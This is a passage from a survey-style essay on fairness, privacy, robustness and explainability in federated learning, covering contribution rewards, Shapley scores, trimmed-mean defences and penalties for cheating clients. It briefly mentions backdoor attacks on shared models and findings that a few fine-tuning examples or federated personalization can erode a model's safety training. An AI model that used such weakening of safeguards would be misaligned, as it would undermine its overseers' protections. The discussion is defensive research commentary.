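Some federations will never have money to distribute. Others consist of competitors, and a company that supplied most of the data may resent a rival getting the same model. Researchers have therefore proposed giving better models to the clients that contribute more.

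Shi, Yu and Leung describe a scheme that sorts clients into levels and trains a model for each level. Lower-level clients give all their data to the higher-level models, while higher-level clients withhold some of theirs from the lower-level models. In another scheme, from a paper Yu co-wrote, participants rate one another and earn points, which they spend on other participants' updates. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds a calculated amount of noise to the combined training data to make the model given as a reward less valuable.

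The survey's main criticism of model rewards is that servers could not precisely control the quality of each client's model. *Aequa* (2025) addresses this with "slimmable" networks, which can run at several sizes, and gives more capable versions to clients that contribute more. The framework works with any method of scoring contributions, but an error in the score can give a client a better or worse model than it earned.

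Model rewards conflict directly with performance fairness. Suppose two clients' contributions are in the ratio 3:2, and the server gives them models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. Jain's index for reward divided by contribution is 1, because the rewards are perfectly proportional to the contributions. But the index for the accuracies themselves is 0.96, because the server deliberately made them unequal.

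Making each model's accuracy proportional to its client's contribution may not make its value proportional. If the task is a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, guessing achieves 0.5. The first model, at 0.9, improves on guessing by 0.4, and the second, at 0.6, by only 0.1, so a 3:2 difference in contribution becomes a 4:1 difference in benefit. If the second client could reach 0.65 alone, its reward is worthless. The points-based scheme handles this better because it aims to make each participant's improvement over its own model proportional to its contribution.

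The money available to pay clients is limited, but a server can easily copy a good model for everyone. Giving some clients a worse model therefore deliberately reduces the total benefit. The case for doing so depends on the larger contributors refusing to take part otherwise, which is plausible for rival companies but much less so for public hospitals.

Rewarding contribution may instead drive away smaller clients. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* identifies a "rich get richer" effect, in which existing model rewards discourage participants with fewer resources. It proposes rewarding contributions during training while letting all participants eventually reach equal performance. This suits the paper's setting, in which data keep arriving and training continues indefinitely, but a project with a fixed number of rounds may end before performance equalizes.

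*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two forms of reward in a mechanism that distributes both money and predictions from the participants' combined models. The mechanism allows for participants with different budgets and needs, so a client with little data could pay for better predictions instead of accepting worse ones. This seems sensible between companies, but it leaves out clients with neither data nor money.

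### How far to trust the scores

All these schemes need a contribution score, and the score depends heavily on the test set. Suppose one hospital's data let the model diagnose every adult correctly, and another's do the same for children. If adults make up 90% of the test patients, the hospitals' Shapley values are 0.9 and 0.1. With equal numbers of adults and children, they are 0.5 each, so the second hospital earns five times as much for the same data.

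Whoever chooses the test set therefore partly decides who gets paid. Some methods don't need a test set. One, described by Tu and colleagues, scores clients by the correlations between the models they upload. This avoids one arbitrary choice, but it may again favour typical clients over unusual ones.

Clients can also influence the model for their own benefit, even if they are not malicious. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) show in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that when clients' data differ, a client can sometimes do better by altering its update in a way that worsens the model's performance. They propose changing the incentives so that honest updates become the better choice.

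In *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues compared existing estimators on accuracy, computation, and resistance to copied data and deliberately wrong labels, and found trade-offs among the three. A federation of strangers should probably put more weight on resisting manipulation, while hospitals under contract can put more weight on accuracy and computation.

Contributions are also hard to score because a client may be very useful early in training and redundant later. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, measure how each client affects the path the model takes during training. They argue that the fixed weights in ordinary averaging cannot reflect contributions that change over time, and that this makes training biased and unstable.

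Taik and colleagues object that such rewards protect the system rather than people, and this objection would hold even if the contribution scores were perfect. An exact, tamper-proof Shapley value would measure only how much a client raised the chosen performance metric, usually average accuracy.

The formula works with any score, which answers part of this objection. If the federation scores a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group, each hospital in the example scores 0 alone, because its model diagnoses either no adults or no children correctly. Together they score 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5 whatever the mix of patients. Having few children in the test set no longer lowers the value of the hospital that treats them. But someone still has to decide which groups count, and a group left out of the test set will not affect the payments.

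## Privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability as joint requirements

Most contribution scores require the server to examine each client's update, and an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Making a federation fairer can therefore make it less private. Yu told AI Singapore that models should be "fair, interpretable, and robust, on top of preserving privacy".

Yu co-wrote two surveys that cover the requirements other than fairness. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) review attacks and defences in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) review explainability, which they call interpretability, in *Towards Interpretable Federated Learning*.

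| Requirement | Protects | Mainly from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Clients' records and the people in them | The server, other clients, eavesdroppers and users of the finished model |
| Robustness | The shared model and those who rely on it | Faulty or malicious clients |
| Fairness | Clients, and groups of people the model serves | Neglect by the server, and training that favours others |
| Explainability | Anyone who has to accept a decision | Decisions that nobody can account for |

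An attacker may work out from the updates whether a particular record was in the training data, or even reconstruct it. The two main kinds of attack on robustness are those that ruin the model generally and "backdoor" attacks, which make it fail only on inputs the attacker chooses, so its overall accuracy still looks normal. Plain averaging of the updates lets a single compromised client shift the shared model by any amount.

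Li and colleagues define interpretability as "the ability of one party to explain or to present their behaviors" concerning models and data, in terms that other parties understand. Different parties need different explanations:

- **The server** may need to know why a client used certain records, or why the model made a certain prediction.
- **Clients** may need to know why the server selected or excluded them, and how it set their rewards.
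- **Developers** may need to know when the model is likely to fail.
- **Regulators, policymakers and civil society groups** may need to know whether the system complies with the rules.

The list does not name patients or loan applicants, although the survey cites European data protection law as giving individuals a right to an explanation. Li and colleagues also apply the definition very broadly, counting Shapley values as a form of interpretability, along with Krum, a defence that picks the update closest to the others. Both help a server decide which clients to favour, but neither gives a hospital much explanation of that decision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not directly evaluated the quality of the explanations their methods produce.

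### Secure aggregation and contribution scores

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else. Suppose client A's update is 1 and client B's is 3. They agree on a secret random number, 57, which A adds to its update and B subtracts. The server receives 58 and −54. It can't recover either update from these numbers, but it can add them to get the correct total of 4.

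With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of the clients' updates. If two clients' updates total 4, for example, the server cannot tell whether each sent 2 or one sent 1 and the other 3. It therefore cannot calculate Shapley values in the usual way, which requires rebuilding the model with and without each client. Lyu and colleagues point out that secure aggregation also makes attacks easier, because nobody can inspect the individual updates. They add that it makes training less transparent, which conflicts with the transparency principle in European data protection law.

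Cryptography offers a partial solution. Li and colleagues describe methods that calculate Shapley values on encrypted data, but say that such privacy techniques need too much computation and communication for weak devices. Totalling the updates within small groups and scoring each group would need fewer resources, but the server would then have no basis for paying members of the same group different amounts.

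It is hard to say how much privacy clients lose by showing their updates. Two well-known attacks reconstructed training data from updates based on at most eight records, whereas real clients usually train on all their data before sending an update. A later attack recovered large batches, but in "vertical" federated learning, where organisations hold different information about the same people. Eight hospitals under contract might reasonably accept this risk in return for accurate scores, but strangers on a data exchange have less reason to.

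### Privacy noise and minorities

Differential privacy usually caps the size of each update and adds random noise to the result. Both steps can hurt unusual clients. For example, a cap of 1.0 cuts an update of 3.0 to a third of its size but leaves an update of 1.0 unchanged.

The noise added for differential privacy matters more for patterns that few clients share. Suppose 900 clients each add 1 to one parameter, ten clients each add 1 to another, and the server adds noise of typical size 10 to both totals. The noise is about 1% of the first total but as large as the second, so the model may learn nothing from the ten clients. Taik and colleagues cite studies finding that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups.

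The server could compensate by selecting the ten clients more often. But Taik and colleagues warn that frequent participation can overexpose a client's data, so the minority would get a better model but less privacy.

If clients do not trust the server to add the noise, each has to add its own, and the noise accumulates. With 1,000 clients each adding independent noise of typical size 10, the total noise is about 316.

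According to Lyu and colleagues, protecting a whole client's participation works only with thousands of clients, and with a handful the model fails to converge. A small group of hospitals can protect individual records instead, but an attacker may still infer properties of a group of records, such as how common a disease is at one hospital. Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, call the loss of performance from differential privacy the most critical open problem in defending against such attacks.

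### Clients that exaggerate their losses

Methods such as q-FFL help badly served clients by giving more influence to those with high losses, so a dishonest client has a reason to exaggerate its loss. Suppose five clients have equal amounts of data and each has a true loss of 0.2. If one reports 0.8, its share of the influence rises from 20% to 50% with q = 1, and to 80% with q = 2.

Honest labelling mistakes can have the same effect. Li and colleagues explain that wrongly labelled records produce high losses, but so do correctly labelled records that are hard to learn. A method should therefore favour high-loss records to find informative ones, but low-loss records to avoid bad labels. Some newer methods try to distinguish hard records from wrong ones, but the survey still lists this as an open problem.

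Ditto, a 2021 method from some of the researchers behind q-FFL, avoids giving high-loss clients more influence. The server trains a shared model w in the ordinary way, or with robust aggregation. Each client k also trains a personal model v, which minimises

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) × ‖v − w‖²,

where Fₖ is the loss on the client's own data and the last term is the squared distance between the two models' parameters. The setting λ determines how closely the personal model follows the shared one.

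Suppose a model has one parameter, v, with a shared value of 1.0, and a client's data favour 3.0, giving a loss of ½(v − 3)². If the client also incurs a penalty of (λ/2)(v − 1)² for departing from the shared value, its best personal value is (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). This is about 2.8 when λ = 0.1, 2.0 when λ = 1, and 1.2 when λ = 9.

An unusual client can thus get a suitable model without having more influence over other clients' models, so it has nothing to gain by exaggerating its loss. A small λ also limits the damage if an attacker corrupts the shared model. However, personalisation requires enough local data, as Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note of such methods generally. It also does little to spread rare knowledge. If one hospital's personal model learns to recognise a rare disease, a second hospital's model may still fail to recognise that hospital's first case.

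### Attackers and honest outliers

Suppose five clients send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0. The plain average is 1.4. A trimmed mean, a common form of robust aggregation, drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.03.

If the fifth client is an attacker, trimming works well. If it sent 300 instead of 3.0, the plain average would rise to 60.8, but the trimmed mean would stay at 1.03. But if the fifth client is the only hospital that treats a rare disease, trimming removes its contribution, possibly in every round, and the model may work poorly for patients with that disease. The five numbers are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish an attacker from an honest hospital.

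Taik and colleagues warn that a client may also lose its reputation, payment and future invitations if the server wrongly treats it as an attacker.

A careful attacker can send updates that look normal. Lyu and colleagues describe attacks that stay within a defence's limits in each round but push the model far off course over many rounds. If an attacker sent 1.05 instead of 3.0, trimming would drop 0.9 and 1.1 and keep the attacker's update, so the rule can exclude an honest hospital while admitting an attacker.

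Some defences, such as FoolsGold, instead reduce the influence of clients whose updates are too similar, because one attacker may control many fake clients. Under this rule, the four ordinary clients could look more suspicious than the fifth.

How much protection a federation needs depends on its members. Lyu and colleagues cite research finding that federated learning is highly robust under realistic conditions, even without special defences. They conclude that tampering with updates is unlikely to be a major risk among banks or hospitals that have contracts and professionally maintained software. Such a federation should probably keep an unusual update and investigate it. An open exchange, such as the marketplace Yu proposes, has stronger reasons to exclude the update, which makes rare data harder to accommodate there.

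More information about the client would help. Ge and Koshizuka (2026), in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning*, propose that clients send signed summaries of the state of their computers, the quality of their data and their compliance with agreed policies. They built a prototype with two simulated participants. The summaries do not yet affect which clients the system selects or how it weights them.

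These summaries could show that a strange update did not come from stale or incomplete data. They would be less useful against a client that lies, because a signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. The most helpful explanation might also reveal the most. Li and colleagues say that only the owner should learn the distribution of a client's data, but a hospital that explains its update by saying "we treat a rare disease" discloses exactly that. The hospital might have to give up some privacy to be treated fairly.

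### Making cheating unprofitable

Shi and colleagues suggest penalties that would make the expected gain from an attack negative. They propose modelling this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The server would decide how to inspect updates and punish cheating, and potential attackers would decide whether to attack.

Suppose a successful attack is worth $1,000, the server catches 10% of attackers, and those it catches gain nothing. The expected gain is 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $9,000 to make attacking unprofitable. If the server catches half of all attackers, a penalty above $1,000 is enough.

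Penalties also fall on honest clients that the server wrongly flags. If it flags a hospital with unusual data 5% of the time, a $9,000 penalty costs that hospital an average of $450 each time it takes part. This may be more than its reward, in which case the penalty drives rare data out of the federation. A right of appeal would help, and so would better detection, because it allows smaller penalties.

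Deterrence also assumes that attackers are rational and that the server can collect the money. Contracts make collection easier when the clients are hospitals. An exchange among strangers would probably need deposits, which small clients may be unable to afford. Inspecting the updates is also difficult if secure aggregation hides them.

### Explanations from the server

Clients currently cannot tell whether they are being treated fairly. Shi and colleagues therefore also want to show them how the server makes decisions and how those decisions affect their interests, without revealing private data.

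FMore, an auction scheme in the survey, already does some of this. Before clients bid, the server announces that it will score each bid by subtracting the price from the value of the resources offered. A client that offers resources worth 10 for a price of 4 scores 6. If it loses to a bid that scored 5, the selection was wrong. But the client needs to see the winning bid to discover this, and that bid may contain a competitor's private information.

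The contribution reports from Yu's eight-hospital project are harder to check. A hospital can see the contribution the system calculated for it, but it would need the other hospitals' updates and the test data to verify the figure. Clients who already doubt the server will gain little trust in it from an explanation that nobody can check. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe work on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a server could use one to prove that it had followed the announced rule, although the rule could still be unfair.

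Explanations can also help attackers. If a server explains exactly why it rejected an update, the client knows what to change next time. Li and colleagues list this kind of misuse as a subject for further research. It may be safer to publish the general rule and let an independent auditor examine individual decisions.

### Comparison with the European requirements

The European Commission's expert group on AI set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues apply them to federated learning. All but one overlap at least partly with Yu's four:

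| European requirement | Closest of Yu's four | What the four leave thin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness | Fallback procedures |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy | Removing a client's influence after training |
| Transparency | Explainability | Records of where data came from |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Inclusive design |
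| Human agency and oversight | Explainability, in part | Power to overrule the system |
| Accountability | Explainability, in part | Audits, legal responsibility and redress |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Energy use and wider social effects |

An explanation helps a person understand a decision but does not give them the power to change it. Oversight is especially difficult in vertical federated learning, where each organisation's part of the model produces an output and a coordinator combines the outputs. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call this a "double black box" because both the separate outputs and their combination are opaque. They know of no research on how people could oversee it. Yu's example of a bank using data from a shopping platform and a ride-hailing app appears to be one such case. Even the bank's staff might not know why the model picked out a particular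 customer.

Accountability requires knowing who is responsible for a harmful model. The European Union's AI Act requires a clear division of responsibilities, but in federated learning the server and clients share them. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, nobody has made a significant effort to resolve this. The "auditable" exchange Yu wants would help, but an audit trail would not be enough to determine who should compensate a patient harmed by the model.

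Societal well-being includes the energy used by repeated local training and communication. It also includes whether a project is worth doing at all, since a federation could meet all four of Yu's requirements and still build a model that harms people outside the federation.

Yu gives much more attention to the fair treatment of those who supply data, but none of the seven headings is specifically about paying them.

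Yu's framing covers harm among participants and harm to people who use or depend on the model. It does not address a model that pursues its own aims.

### Meeting the requirements together

In their survey, Lyu and colleagues found no work that achieved six goals at once: fast training, good performance, efficient communication, fault tolerance, privacy, and robustness to both poisoning and free-riders. Their list omits explainability and fairness between groups of people. Some researchers had combined two requirements, such as fairness with privacy or fairness with robustness. The survey describes an "inherent conflict" between privacy and robustness, because defences usually need information that privacy methods hide.

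More recent reviews suggest the problem remains. In 2025, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues still listed training that is both private and robust as a gap. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) finds that earlier surveys mostly examine robustness from one angle at a time. Researchers also use different datasets, attacks and measures, which makes their methods hard to compare. A defence that looks fair on one division of the data may not be fair on another.

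Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, make the conflicts harder to manage. Yu told AI Singapore that his team was looking into combining them with its federated work. Each client usually leaves most of the model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter, and the server averages the clients' adapters. Li and colleagues warn that existing explanation methods, designed mainly for tasks such as classifying images, do not directly apply to federated language models.

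Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that privacy protections can prevent the server from detecting when personalized models go wrong. They describe six types of failure, including growing bias, widening gaps in performance between clients and the gradual loss of safety training. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for 20 clients out of 1,000, the average falls only from 90% to 89.2%, so a server that receives only the average could easily miss the problem.

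Oh and Bui compared six benchmarks for federated learning with six for models that evaluators can access directly. The federated benchmarks mostly measured how well the system trained. None of them measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Only one partly covered the loss of safety training, which four of the other six measured directly. No benchmark combined the two kinds of evaluation. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement.

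This is good evidence of a gap in testing, but it does not show how often the failures occur in real federations. The most worrying evidence about safety comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where one study found that as few as ten examples could weaken a model's safeguards. Averaging many adapters might dilute such damage or spread it to other clients.

Oh and Bui call for audits that use only combined information from clients. In a simple version, each client would test the model locally, and secure aggregation would count the failures. The count could show that 20 clients had a problem without revealing which ones. It would still depend on clients reporting accurately, and the server could not help those 20 unless they identified themselves.
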